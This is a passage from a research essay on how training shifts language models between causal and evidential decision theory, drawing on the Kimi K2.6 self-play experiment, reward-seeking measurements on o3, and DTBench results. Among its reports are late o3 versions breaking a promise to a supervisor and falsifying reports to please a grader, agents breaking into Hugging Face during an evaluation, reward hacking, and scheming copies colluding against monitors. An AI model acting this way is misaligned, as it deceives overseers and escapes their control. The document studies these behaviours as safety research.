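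Oesterheld concludes that designers who want to leave the decision theory to the overseer should have her score each action before she learns anything new about the world. This makes her scores less accurate and may slow learning. If she bases her scores on both the action and its results, the designers have to get both her decision theory and the agent's right.

His analysis covers single decisions by an agent that already follows CDT or EDT, and it leaves open which theory trained systems resemble. Part of the answer follows from the training updates described earlier. When the score depends only on the choice, the rewards for one-boxing and two-boxing don't vary with the policy. The term that ordinary training omits is then zero, so training moves the model towards whichever choice the overseer scores higher.

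An EDT overseer can still teach two-boxing if she already knows how likely the model is to one-box. Suppose she knows that the model one-boxes 70% of the time, and the predictor knows only this and fills the box 70% of the time. The model's actual choice then gives her no evidence about whether the box is full, so she scores one-boxing at 700,000 and two-boxing at 701,000. Her position is like that of the smoker who has already noticed her urge. Commenters on *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas*, a 2026 forum post, disagreed over whether PPO, a common training method, produces EDT or CDT, and part of their dispute was about this point. One thought that a training process that already had access to the policy's probabilities could count as evidential and still favour two-boxing.

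### Mallen's argument about reward-seekers

If the grader does see the results, the agent's own theory matters. Alex Mallen, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gave an argument about it in a 2026 post titled "Reward-seekers will probably behave according to causal decision theory". It can be set out in four steps:

1. Common training algorithms strengthen actions that cause more reward in their own episode, meaning the single run through a task in which the model took them.
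2. Training has produced a reward-seeker, which chooses its actions by asking what will get it more reward.
3. A reward-seeker that gave weight to what its actions merely indicate would sometimes pass up reward that it could have caused. Training would weaken that habit and leave a model that counts only causal effects.
4. The model goes on choosing this way in situations unlike its training.

The second step matters because a model without a general aim could learn to take both boxes in training as a habit specific to one kind of task, without learning anything about decision theory. A reward-seeker chooses its actions in every task by estimating which will get the most reward, so correcting how it makes that estimate in one task could plausibly affect its choices in others.

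Such a model would also have no causal reason to cooperate in the twin prisoner's dilemma. According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, a reward-seeker cares only about the reward for its current actions, so copies of it generally don't share a goal. A model that doesn't value its copy's reward would cooperate only if it took its own choice as evidence of the copy's, and according to the third step, training removes that reasoning.

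### One answer's reward or the whole group's

The first step holds for the standard update, REINFORCE, and for other methods that compare actions drawn from a single policy. It also holds for GRPO, a popular method for language models, because each answer gets its own score even though GRPO samples a group of answers to the same prompt and uses their average score as the baseline.

In an example from a commenter on the Kimi post, a model one-boxes with probability *p* and earns 10*p* minus 1 if it takes one box, or 10*p* if it takes both. Suppose *p* is 75%, and three answers in a group of four take one box. Those three score 6.5 each and the fourth scores 7.5, for an average of 6.75. The update weakens the one-boxing answers, which are 0.25 below average, and strengthens the two-boxing answer, which is 0.75 above it. The 10*p* makes no difference because all four answers share it. An update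 that used raw scores would be much noisier but would still push towards two-boxing on average.

Training differs more when several copies share one reward. The Kimi post's discussion suggests that AI companies probably do this when they train a model to work as a team of subagents. A shared reward teaches the copies to cooperate in the twin prisoner's dilemma, because cooperating always raises the pair's total. This is compatible with Mallen's conclusion, since a causal reward-seeker also cooperates if doing so causes a higher shared reward. In Newcomb's problem, it would still take both boxes if the predictor knew only its policy, because no team member's choice can affect what is in the box.

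Shared rewards could also change how a model reasons. One commenter argued that training a model to cooperate with its copies would push it away from CDT, because the main theories it already knows that support cooperation are EDT, FDT and UDT. Another doubted this and thought a company could simply teach the model to consider each choice from the developer's point of view. The payoffs alone don't determine which way of reasoning a model would learn.

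The third step also depends on how the model understands "its own reward". If it wanted high scores for every copy of itself, it would have a causal reason to cooperate with a copy. It might also give up some reward now to get more in later episodes, though training would tend to weaken this, since the update credits an action only with reward from the same episode. The researcher Alexander Meinke has questioned arguments that a model's goals will refer only to its current run, because training on ordinary text may favour goals that concern something in the real world. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes a possible model that cares about the return on a single action but usually behaves like one that cares about the whole episode.

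### Whether models care about reward

A high score doesn't show that a model is aiming for high scores. Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that training most directly strengthens a model's pursuit of reward when the model was already choosing actions to get reward. Otherwise, training could just as well strengthen the aim of solving the problem, or a routine that happens to work.

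Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward-seeking from reward-hacking, which means getting a high reward in a way the designers didn't intend. A simple program that learned to spin a boat in circles for points was reward-hacking but not reward-seeking, because it had no concept of reward. A model is reward-seeking without reward-hacking if it considers faking a test result but decides against it because a grader would probably notice.

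The best measurements so far come from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and OpenAI. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's behaviour changes when its beliefs about the grader change. The researchers didn't want to state the grader's preferences in the prompt, because a capable model might recognise a test and do what it thought the testers wanted.

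They trained two copies of a model on invented memos, news articles and papers, roughly 9,000 for each copy. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers Python code that builds lists in a single expression, called a comprehension, and users prefer ordinary loops. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are reversed. The documents describe only what graders and users like, so the copies can't simply imitate a model that follows the grader. Both copies then write code, and the measure is

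gap = (share of comprehensions when the grader prefers them) − (share when the grader prefers loops)

A positive gap means that the model agrees with the grader. If the shares were 80% and 30%, for example, the gap would be 50 percentage points.

The second party is needed because a model may assume that one authority shares another's preferences. In early trials with only one party, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favored comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must endorse the law, and wrote comprehensions. To check the final method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On a set of short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had learned to please.

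They then tested several versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different points during capabilities training that included no safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more often with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law, though the trend was stronger on some evaluations than on others. The models' preferences among the other three changed comparatively little.

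In a further test, of honesty, the model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then needed that tool to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

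OpenAI's leadership and the grader had opposite preferences in each case, so the late version usually broke its promise when it believed that its developers wanted honesty and the grader didn't. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a post by the same researchers, reports a similar pattern in a second test, about falsifying regulatory reports. It also describes a late version that answered 4 when asked for a random odd number, because stray text in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even ones.

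Training a model to cheat had a large effect too. Redwood Research had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to exploit flaws in coding tests. That version's average gap in favour of the grader was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model, although the exploits it had learned never appeared in the documents. A similarly trained version of Kimi K2.5, which had a weaker tendency to cheat, changed much less.

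These results make the second step of Mallen's argument credible for some models, at least on tasks like their training tasks. They don't show that a finished o3, after safety training, behaves this way in ordinary conversation. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular range of tasks. They also define it more broadly than is necessary for Mallen's argument. Their "grader" can be a monitor watching a deployed model, and their definition includes models that seek approval only as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. Such a model has goals that extend beyond the episode, and it might cooperate with its copies to achieve them.

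The measurements also don't directly test the third step. If a grader likes comprehensions, writing one both causes a higher score and is evidence of a higher score, so a causal and an evidential reward-seeker would write the same code. Only a task in which causal and evidential reasoning lead to different choices could distinguish them.

### Choices without a grader

The fourth step is the most speculative. Højmark and colleagues point out that if no grader is present, the approval a reward-seeker was pursuing is undefined, so its training gives little indication of what it will do. This would apply to a deployed reward-seeker that faces Newcomb's problem when nobody will ever score its choice.

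The model could treat the money as its reward and reason causally, as Mallen's argument predicts, in which case it would take both boxes. It could also imagine a grader, and its choice would then depend on the decision theory it attributed to that grader. Meinke suggests that a reward-seeker might consider what a good grader would reward if there were one, and a commenter on the Kimi post thinks models increasingly consider what their developer would score highly. Or the model could fall back on some other goal or habit and the style of reasoning that went with it.

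Training can affect more than the trained task. After training on prisoner's dilemmas against its own copies, Kimi K2.6 was more likely to favour CDT even in abstract discussion. That shows a change in what the model endorses, but nobody established that it was seeking reward.

### A grader that prefers one-boxing

Suppose a company wants its model to write well about decision theory and uses another model as the grader. The grader finds the case for one-boxing more convincing. It gives 0.9 to a well-argued answer that takes one box and 0.4 to an equally well-argued answer that takes both. If the model one-boxes with probability *p*, the average effect of the standard update on its parameter θ is proportional to

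(0.9 − 0.4) × dp/dθ = 0.5 × dp/dθ

This is positive whatever *p* is, so training makes one-boxing more common. Q-learning and evolution strategies would favour it too, as long as the model sometimes tries it. The grader only needs to give one-boxing higher marks consistently. It doesn't need to follow EDT, and there doesn't need to be a predictor.

A grader's preference for one-boxing can outweigh the extra money from two-boxing. In Bell and colleagues' version, two-boxing always earns 5 more on average, so a bonus of more than 5 for one-boxing would make training favor one-boxing instead.

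One commenter on the Kimi post described a less openly biased grader, an AI evaluator that predicts one-boxers will do well and uses that prediction as the reward. Such an evaluator is an EDT overseer that sees only the agent's choice. Another commenter thought this would work consistently only if the evaluator wasn't much less capable than the model it scored. That seems reasonable, since the evaluator has to recognise Newcomb-like problems.

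A defender of Mallen's argument can accept all this. A causal reward-seeker would also one-box for such a grader, because taking one box causes a higher score. All four steps of the argument could be true of a model that one-boxed every time in training. But they don't imply that a model which reasons causally about its score will also reason causally about the money.

For the same reason, years of one-boxing under this grader wouldn't show that the model had become an evidential agent. It might have been persuaded by the arguments it was rewarded for writing, or it might only have learned what graders reward. Højmark and colleagues' method could help distinguish these possibilities. Researchers could train one copy of the model on documents in which graders reward one-boxing and its developers prefer two-boxing, and a second copy on documents with these preferences reversed. If the second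 copy switched to taking both boxes, the model had probably been one-boxing to get a high score from the grader.

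## Kimi K2.6 trained on prisoner's dilemmas against its copies

Bell and colleagues proved that certain learners can settle only on ratifiable policies, which in the twin prisoner's dilemma means always defecting. Unlike those learners, a language model has been trained on arguments for CDT and EDT and can be asked which theory is correct, so training that makes it defect might also change its answer. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports an August 2026 test of this on Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model learned to defect against its copies and became 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct decision theory.

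### Thirty-two disguised dilemmas

The researchers used 32 prompts, each describing a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the model and a copy of itself that reads the same prompt. In one, two stallholders at a fair each decide whether to keep the standard price or slash it. Others involve fishing boats, rival laboratories and mountaineers. A few barely look like games. In one of these, the model writes a haiku, and mentioning a river counts as cooperating. The prompts avoided words such as "prisoner", "defect" and "twin", but Kimi reliably recognised the game anyway.

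Sixteen of the 32 prompts use the payoffs already given for the twin prisoner's dilemma, where a lone defector gets 2 and the other player loses 1. In the other 16, a lone defector gets 10. Four of those 16 also state that the model's choice has no direct effect on the copy's and that the two choices may differ, which is the main premise of the causal argument for defecting.

Kimi gave 512 answers at each training step, 16 to each prompt. The researchers scored the answers and adjusted a small adapter, a set of parameters added to the model, but left the original parameters unchanged. Training converged after 70 steps.

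### How a group of answers changes the model

Each answer's score is its average payoff against the other 15 answers to the same prompt. The update is a variant of GRPO, so it makes answers that scored above the group's mean more likely and those that scored below it less likely.

Suppose 8 of the 16 answers cooperate, on a prompt where a lone defector gets 2. A cooperator meets 7 other cooperators and 8 defectors, and a defector meets 8 cooperators and 7 other defectors:

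Cooperator: (7 × 1 + 8 × (−1)) / 15 = −0.07

Defector: (8 × 2 + 7 × 0) / 15 = 1.07

The mean score is 0.5. The cooperators are 0.57 below it and the defectors 0.57 above it, so the update makes defection more likely. If all 16 had cooperated, each would have scored 1, twice this group's mean, but the update would not have reinforced cooperation because every score would have equalled the mean.

| Cooperators in the group | Cooperator's score | Defector's score | Mean | Cooperator minus mean | Defector minus mean |
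|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.00 | – | 1.00 | 0 | – |
| 15 | 0.87 | 2.00 | 0.94 | −0.07 | +1.06 |
| 8 | −0.07 | 1.07 | 0.50 | −0.57 | +0.57 |
| 1 | −1.00 | 0.13 | 0.06 | −1.06 | +0.07 |
| 0 | – | 0.00 | 0.00 | – | 0 |

The mean is the share of answers that cooperate, but in every mixed group a defector scores 1.13 more than a cooperator. The pressure to defect disappears only when all 16 answers agree, which happens in about 19% of groups if the model cooperates 90% of the time and in about 85% if it cooperates 99% of the time. Training would never start on a prompt where Kimi always cooperated. The researchers chose prompts on which its initial rate of cooperation varied.

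Scoring every answer against all the others also makes training steadier than pairing them at random would. In a group of two cooperators and two defectors, random pairing would match the cooperators with each other one time in three. They would then get 1 each and the defectors 0, so that update would favour cooperation. The other two times, each cooperator would meet a defector and get −1, while the defector got 2. Random pairing would therefore still favour defection on average, but with more noise.

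By one commenter's figures, Kimi's average reward fell from 0.95 to 0.001 during training. The commenter thought an algorithm that does this must be badly broken. The researchers replied that standard reinforcement learning improves a policy against fixed opponents, whereas here the opponent changes along with the policy. Against an opponent that keeps cooperating 90% of the time, always defecting earns 1.8 and cooperating 90% of the time earns 0.9. The trained model would beat its earlier self, and it does badly only against a copy with the same training.

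All this assumes that the copies make separate random draws. A commenter on Mallen's argument on Redwood Research's blog imagined a version where the two copies share their random numbers and so always act alike. Every cooperator would then get 1 and every defector 0. In a group with 8 of each, the cooperators would be 0.5 above the mean, and the same update would teach the model to cooperate.

### What the model came to endorse

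The researchers published Kimi's reasoning about the market stalls from three stages of training. At the first step, Kimi notices that slashing the price is better whatever the other vendor does, debates at length whether an identical copy could choose differently, and holds the price. By step 70, it expects both vendors to slash because the other is a copy, and it slashes. These are single answers, but they match the general trend in Kimi's choices.

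To see whether the change went beyond the games, the researchers asked Kimi 1,000 times which decision theory it thought was correct. The 3.4-fold increase comes from these answers and is far too large to be chance. When Kimi didn't choose CDT, it mostly preferred FDT or UDT to EDT.

Kimi K2.6 also answered the 130 questions about attitudes in the DTBench benchmark, where an answer can side with EDT, with CDT, with both or with neither. After training, 24 answers had moved from EDT to CDT, 2 had moved the other way, and 1 had moved from neither to CDT. The net shift from EDT to CDT was about a third of the answers that had originally sided with EDT alone. "Siding with EDT" is a loose description, because someone who favoured FDT would give the same answers to many of these questions.

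Of the 24 questions, 8 involved several parties, 7 involved a predictor, 3 were prisoner's dilemmas against copies, and 3 were stag hunts, in which joining a group hunt gives the best result if enough others join, but hunting alone is safer. Only 3 were abstract, and both of the answers that moved back towards EDT were to abstract questions, so the net change on abstract questions was a single answer. The benchmark gives decent evidence that the training carried over to other concrete problems, including ones with predictors, which the training hadn't included. The evidence that the training changed Kimi's views in the abstract comes mostly from the open question.

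After training, Kimi still answered just under 90% of the benchmark's capability questions correctly, so it hadn't simply become confused about the theories. Its score fell slightly, but the decline was too small to distinguish clearly from noise.

### Its opinion of LessWrong

In a 2013 survey, about nine times as many LessWrong users favored one-boxing as two-boxing. One of the attitude questions describes this result and asks whether, given this result, the model agrees more with EDT or CDT. Before training, Kimi answered EDT and treated the users' opinion as evidence. After an earlier trial run, it answered CDT and called the users "wannabe rationalists".

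The researchers mostly ruled out the possibility that training had turned the model against people who disagreed with its new theory. In about 1,000 samples each from the original and final models, the share of answers favouring CDT on this question rose from 11.8% to 25.4%. Claude Opus 5 compared passages from Kimi's reasoning without knowing which version had written them. Answers that favoured CDT were harsher about LessWrong both before and after training, but among answers with the same conclusion, training made no clear difference to the harshness. The original Kimi could be just as rude, and in one sample it called the forum a "hive mind".

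When asked directly whether LessWrong's users are systematically overconfident, the trained model agreed 58 times in 100, down from 80, so its answers were if anything more favorable to them. Its answers to about a dozen other questions showed no large change in its general opinion of the forum.

After training, Kimi's view of cooperation depended heavily on whether the question mentioned LessWrong, where people defend cooperating. Asked whether it is irrational to cooperate in a twin prisoner's dilemma, Kimi said yes 0 times in 20 before training and 18 times in 20 afterwards. Asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in the twin prisoner's dilemma, it said yes 0 times in 20 both before and after. In its reasoning on the second question, it seemed to persuade itself that cooperation is rational. Training seems to have changed which of several familiar arguments the model produces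 first, rather than giving it a settled view.

### When EDT defects as well

An agent that defects against its copy may be causal or evidential. As in Newcomb's problem, an evidential agent that already knows how likely it is to cooperate learns nothing about the copy from its own choice, so it defects too.

At the other extreme, suppose the agent is sure that it either always cooperates or always defects on this prompt but doesn't know which. Its choice then reveals what the copy will do, so EDT recommends cooperating.

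To find where the advice changes, let *m* be the cooperation rate that the agent expects of itself, and let *v* be the variance of its uncertainty about that rate, meaning the average squared distance between the true rate and *m*. The copy has the same rate but makes its own draw. Then

P(copy cooperates | I cooperate) = m + v/m

P(copy cooperates | I defect) = m − v/(1 − m)

With a payoff of 2 for lone defection, cooperating is worth twice the first probability minus 1, and defecting is worth twice the second. Cooperating is therefore better when

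2v/m + 2v/(1 − m) > 1

which simplifies to

v > m(1 − m)/2

*m*(1 − *m*) is the variance of a single choice, counting cooperation as 1 and defection as 0. So EDT recommends cooperating only if the agent's ignorance of its own rate accounts for more than half of the variance in its choice. The rest comes from randomness in the individual choice, which the copy doesn't share. If *m* is one half, *v* has to be above 0.125.

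| What the agent believes about its rate | v | Chance that the copy makes the same choice | EDT's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is exactly 50% | 0 | 50% | Defect |
| Every rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely | 0.083 | 67% | Defect |
| Extreme rates are likelier (the Jeffreys prior, a standard U-shaped curve) | 0.125 | 75% | Either |
| It is 0% or 100%, with equal chances | 0.25 | 100% | Cooperate |

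The 75% in the third row is Lewis's threshold for these payoffs. An agent at this threshold is so close to indifferent between cooperating and defecting that seeing just one of its own earlier answers to the prompt would make it defect.

On the prompts that pay 10 for lone defection, an evidential agent needs much stronger evidence that its copy will choose as it does before it cooperates. If *m* is one half, ignorance of the rate has to account for more than five sixths of the variance, so the copy must be at least 92% likely to make the same choice. An evidential agent could easily have defected on many of these prompts.

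Nobody measured how well Kimi knew its own cooperation rates. The researchers point out that such rates are hard to judge by introspection, like guessing how often you play paper in rock-paper-scissors. Kimi's printed reasoning at the start of training assumes that the two copies will almost certainly match, which would be true only on prompts where its cooperation rate was close to 0% or 100%. Training has the least effect on those prompts, because the answers in a group of 16 seldom differ. It has the most effect on prompts where Kimi's answers varied a lot, and an evidential agent that knew its answers varied this much would have defected.

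### Learning a theory or learning an association

A commenter who generally prefers FDT thought it probably also recommends defecting in this set-up, and another commenter agreed. Neither explained why. One possible reason is that the update uses only how far each answer is above or below the group's mean, and these differences always add up to zero. If the differences were what the copies cared about, they would gain nothing by all cooperating, so FDT would give them no reason to cooperate.

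Kimi's prompts didn't mention the group's mean, however, and on the payoffs they did mention, FDT favours always cooperating in half the training set and a mixture of cooperating and defecting in the other half. Where lone defection earns 2, a policy of cooperating with probability *p* earns *p* on average, so the best policy is always to cooperate. Where lone defection earns 10, the same policy earns 9*p* − 8*p*², which is highest at a *p* of about 56%. An FDT agent that could randomise would defect nearly half the time on those prompts, because two copies that choose differently earn 9 between them.

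If either EDT or FDT can justify defecting, Kimi could have learned to defect without moving towards CDT. The first commenter still found the result unsurprising, because CDT offers the simplest argument for defecting and is probably associated with defection in prisoner's dilemmas generally. A third commenter described training as something like Bayesian updating. It favours model settings that would have made the rewarded answers likely, and a writer who accepts CDT is more likely than most to defect.

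On this explanation, Kimi's new opinion of CDT might have little to do with learning to reason about causes. Researchers could check this by training the model on prisoner's dilemmas against strangers whose choices are independent of its own, where CDT, EDT and FDT all recommend defecting. If Kimi's endorsement of CDT rose by a similar amount, the association would explain most of the effect. If it hardly changed, playing against copies must have contributed to the original effect.

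Whatever the mechanism, the finding is useful to developers who want a model to hold a particular view on decision theory, because rewarding the model for winning games can shift that view.

### How far this applies to commercial training

The researchers claim only to have shown that the effect is possible. They designed the experiment so that the effect could be observed with few resources, and they think it very unlikely that companies train commercial models on anything that mirrors the twin prisoner's dilemma so closely. Similar pressures could arise in ordinary multi-agent training, of which there may be vastly more, but they would probably be weaker and noisier. The researchers have no good estimate of how large the effect would be there. They also think a company might easily override it by training the model to hold the views the company wants.

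They propose a contest to find out. One team would try to build realistic training that reliably makes a model favour CDT, and another would try to prevent it. The defending team might teach the model to follow whatever policy it would want all its copies to follow. On prompts where the payoff for lone defection is 2, such a model would always cooperate, leaving no defectors to reinforce. The attacking team could respond by raising that payoff to 4. The best shared policy would then be to cooperate 75% of the time, and every group would again contain defectors with above-average scores. The defenders could then give the model an outside source of random numbers, so that it would defect one time in four by following the number.

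Alternatively, the defenders could tell the model to use CDT in these tasks. The model might then attribute its defections to the instruction and stop defecting once the instruction was removed. The researchers warn that this could backfire by making the model produce more causal reasoning, which training could then reinforce.

### Selfish, generous and reciprocating players

Other researchers have found the same drift towards defection in repeated games, where players can respond to each other's earlier moves. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained several open models by self-play on three such games, rewarding each player for its own winnings. Every model ended up greedy in every game, although all of them had started out more cooperative in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

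In Trust-and-Split, their most elaborate game, two players divide ten coins each round. Each player gets a private hand of rock, paper or scissors, and each coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. The players exchange messages, then each proposes how many coins to take. If they ask for more than ten in total, they split the coins in proportion to their requests. Both do best over time if they tell the truth about their hands and the player with the winning hand takes all the coins.

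Piche and colleagues compared three kinds of training on this game. Rewarding each player for its own winnings produced defectors, which told the truth about their hands and then tried to take everything. Rewarding both players with the sum of their winnings produced cooperators. A method called Advantage Alignment produced players that mostly treated the other player the way it treated them. The table shows average winnings per round.

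| First player | Second player | First player wins | Second player wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defector | Defector | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Cooperator | Cooperator | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Cooperator | Defector | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Reciprocator | Reciprocator | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Reciprocator | Cooperator | 44.9 | 37.1 |
| Reciprocator | Defector | 26.2 | 30.0 |

The cooperators do almost perfectly with each other but have no defense against a defector. This is an obvious risk for a company that trains its agents only with each other and then deploys them to interact with other people's agents.

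Advantage Alignment changes how strongly the update reinforces an action. Leaving out the discounting of older rounds, the weight on an action is

A(own) + β × A(partner) × S

where A(own) and A(partner) are how much better than usual things went for each player after the action, S is the sum of the player's own earlier values of A, and β is a constant. Suppose β is 1, and an action costs the player 0.5 and gains its partner 1. If earlier rounds went well and S is 2, the weight is −0.5 + 2 = 1.5, so the update strengthens the generous action. If earlier rounds went badly and S is −2, the weight is −2.5 and the update weakens it. The player learns to be generous to partners who have treated it well.

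Piche and colleagues trained a new agent solely to maximize its own winnings against a fixed reciprocator, and it learned to cooperate. A similar agent, trained against a fixed copy of the much larger gpt-oss-120b set to use little reasoning, learned to cheat, sometimes by claiming that scissors beat rock. Advantage Alignment isn't yet dependable. Two of its eight training runs produced greedy agents, and all three runs with the same settings on a model from another family broke down and produced malformed text.

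In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) got small sequence models to cooperate without shared rewards or a special update. They trained the models on prisoner's dilemmas of 100 rounds. Each model played half its games against another learner and half against simple fixed players with randomly chosen habits, and it had to work out from the play which kind it faced. Models trained this way learned to cooperate with each other. If they played only against another learner, or if the researchers identified the opponent at the start, they ended up defecting.

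Weis and colleagues attribute this to training against varied opponents, which teaches a model to adapt within a game. In their account, an opponent can exploit such a model by rewarding it for concessions. When two adaptive models try to exploit each other this way, each pushes the other towards cooperating.

Neither Piche's nor Weis's training gives a model a reason to abandon CDT. In a repeated game, cooperating now can cause the other player to cooperate later, so a CDT agent has a reason to cooperate. Kimi's prompts offered no later rounds, so this reason didn't apply. A model could learn from either kind of training to reciprocate very well and still defect in a one-shot game against its copy.

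### A team of copies with one reward

The largest test of shared rewards used Avalon-M1-Mini, a model with 120 billion parameters. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, trained it to work as an organisation in 147 environments. One copy acts as chief executive and can hire up to eight others as specialists, who talk over a message board. Every word that any member wrote got the same credit, based on how the whole organisation did, so no copy could gain at another's expense.

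In their work, they became more helpful. Early in training, a specialist planned or offered to help a teammate in about 10% of team runs, and near the end this was approaching 60%. Zarov and colleagues then tested the model on games that it hadn't trained on, where each player had its own payoff:

| Game | At step 50 | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods: share of money given to a common pool | 49% | 81% at step 100, 31% at step 150, 51% at step 200 |
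| Public goods, with a chance to punish others | 94–97% | 94–97% |
| Stag hunt: share choosing to join the hunt | 98% | 56% |
| Two teams: share of tokens spent against the other team | 56% | about 2% at steps 150–165, then 10–12% |

A shared reward didn't make the model more cooperative in general. It became less spiteful towards a rival team, but the tokens it saved went to itself and its own team. A pool that would have helped both teams never got more than 1%. The fall in cooperation in the stag hunt is the most striking, because joining the hunt was best for everyone if at least six of the eight players joined. In the reasoning that Zarov and colleagues quote, players worry that too few others will join, so they take the guaranteed payoff. Expressions of self-interest didn't become more common.

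Those players forecast the others' choices and then respond to them, as a causal agent would. An evidential agent that knew the other seven were copies of itself would give more weight to its own choice as evidence about theirs. The study didn't test the model's decision theory, so this is only suggestive. The players' behavior does count against assuming that copies which share a reward in training will later trust each other in a game where the reward isn't shared.

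The model also played a crew of eight whose air would run out unless two of them left to die. Through step 190, enough left in time in all 270 runs, and fewer died unnecessarily as training went on. At step 200, too few left in time in 2 of 30 runs. In those runs, the crew drew lots, most of those chosen declined to go, and nobody else volunteered.

A shared reward can teach an agent to give up its own score. Suppose every member of a team gets the team's total, and one member can abandon a task worth 1 to help two others finish tasks worth 1 each. The total rises by 1, so training reinforces the sacrifice. Some people suspect that this kind of training explains an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security evaluation. Some of the agents gave up their own scores to find information useful to the others, although the evaluation scored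 each agent separately.

OpenAI has confirmed that it trains agents to work together, but it isn't publicly known whether these agents shared a reward. They might instead have made sacrifices because they were following instructions that other agents left on their message board. An agent trained on a shared reward would make a sacrifice when it judged that the group would benefit, while an obedient agent would do so when another agent asked. The accounts of the incident include examples of both.

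## What language models say about decision theory

Training against its own copies made Kimi K2.6 more likely to name CDT as the correct decision theory. Most strong language models of 2026 lean against CDT and usually take one box when given Newcomb's problem. Models that understand decision theory better tend to reject CDT's advice more often. Nobody has established why, and it is hard to tell which theory they favour instead.

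### Knowing the theories and taking sides

Most of the evidence comes from DTBench, the benchmark on which Kimi's attitudes shifted. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the benchmark has 537 multiple-choice questions about Newcomb-like problems. The decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld wrote most of them, as part of a team at Redwood Research.

Of these, 407 are capability questions, which have objectively correct answers. A typical one describes a scenario and asks what CDT would recommend. For Newcomb's problem, the correct answer is to take both boxes, even if the respondent favors taking one. The other 130 are attitude questions, which have no correct answer, such as whether to take one box or two. A model that picks one box gives the answer EDT recommends.

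*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, August 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 got 98% of the capability questions right, compared with 40% for guessing. A second expert, Emery Cooper, had independently checked every question, so the highest possible score should be very close to 100%. Fable 5 missed only about eight questions, so the test can hardly distinguish between the best models any more.

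A model may know what each theory recommends without being a good judge of which theory is right. Cooper and colleagues also tested how well models' ratings of arguments matched experts' ratings, on subjects that included decision theory. Even the best models fell well short of the level the researchers think is possible.

### Anthropic's tests of its own models

Anthropic publishes a system card, a long document about safety and capability tests, with each major model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, from June, includes results on DTBench. (The two are the same model, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards.)

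The company wants to know how future models may deal with copies of themselves. Models that favour EDT might be able to cooperate with each other without communicating. That could make it harder to use a model to monitor its copies, but easier for other agents to cooperate with the model. A preference for CDT wouldn't be clearly safer. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* suggests that some ways of taking over might be harder for scheming models if they followed CDT, but that causal agents working for the same company might also be more likely to fight turf wars, which could endanger its security.

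In Anthropic's results, Claude models that answered more capability questions correctly also agreed with EDT more often, as Oesterheld and colleagues had found for other models in 2024. Both scores rose when Anthropic turned up the effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons before it answers. Anthropic also cites Mallen's argument that reinforcement learning may push models in the opposite direction, towards CDT. The results don't refute this argument, which is about reward-seekers, because other parts of training could outweigh the effect he describes.

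Anthropic then read the reasoning behind Mythos 5's answers to the attitude questions. At the highest effort setting, most transcripts mentioned FDT. In 102 transcripts, the model worked out what FDT or a similar theory would recommend:

| What Mythos 5 concluded about FDT's advice | Transcripts | Times it followed FDT |
|---|---|---|
| It agrees with EDT and disagrees with CDT | 90 | 90 |
| It agrees with CDT and disagrees with EDT | 12 | 10 |

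FDT fits 100 of the 102 answers, EDT fits at most 92, and CDT fits 10. Anthropic suggests that the apparent trend towards EDT may instead be a trend towards FDT.

That is plausible, but only 12 transcripts separate the two theories. Also, no expert had labelled the questions with FDT's advice, so Mythos 5 decided what FDT recommends. If the model sometimes settled on an answer first and then found that FDT supported it, its answers would match FDT's advice just as well.

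In one of the ten transcripts where Mythos 5 followed FDT over EDT, it faced a version of XOR blackmail with a possible scandal in place of termites. It worked out that an evidential agent would pay, dismissed this as "managing the news", and refused. It also identified the problem's source as a paper by Yudkowsky and Soares, recalled that they favour refusing, and noted that the expected answer was "No". A model that reasons like this may be giving the expected answer rather than deciding what it would do about a blackmailer. Anthropic acknowledges that the model's awareness of being tested may have affected its answer.

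Anthropic doesn't include this evaluation in every card. The tables of contents in its 2026 cards for Claude Opus 4.8 (May), Claude Opus 5 (July) and Claude Fable 5.1 (September) list no section on decision theory.

### Why the test can barely detect FDT

EDT and FDT give the same answer to nearly all of DTBench's attitude questions. If they differed on five of the 130, a perfect EDT agent would agree with EDT on all 130, and a perfect FDT agent would agree with EDT on 125, or 96%. A real model could also agree with EDT 96% of the time for many reasons other than following FDT.

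The few questions that do separate the theories can also be misleading. In XOR blackmail, FDT and CDT both recommend refusing to pay, so a model that switched from EDT to FDT would seem to have moved towards CDT. In Parfit's hitchhiker and counterfactual mugging, ordinary EDT and CDT both recommend refusing to pay, so a model that pays, as FDT and UDT recommend, matches neither EDT nor CDT.

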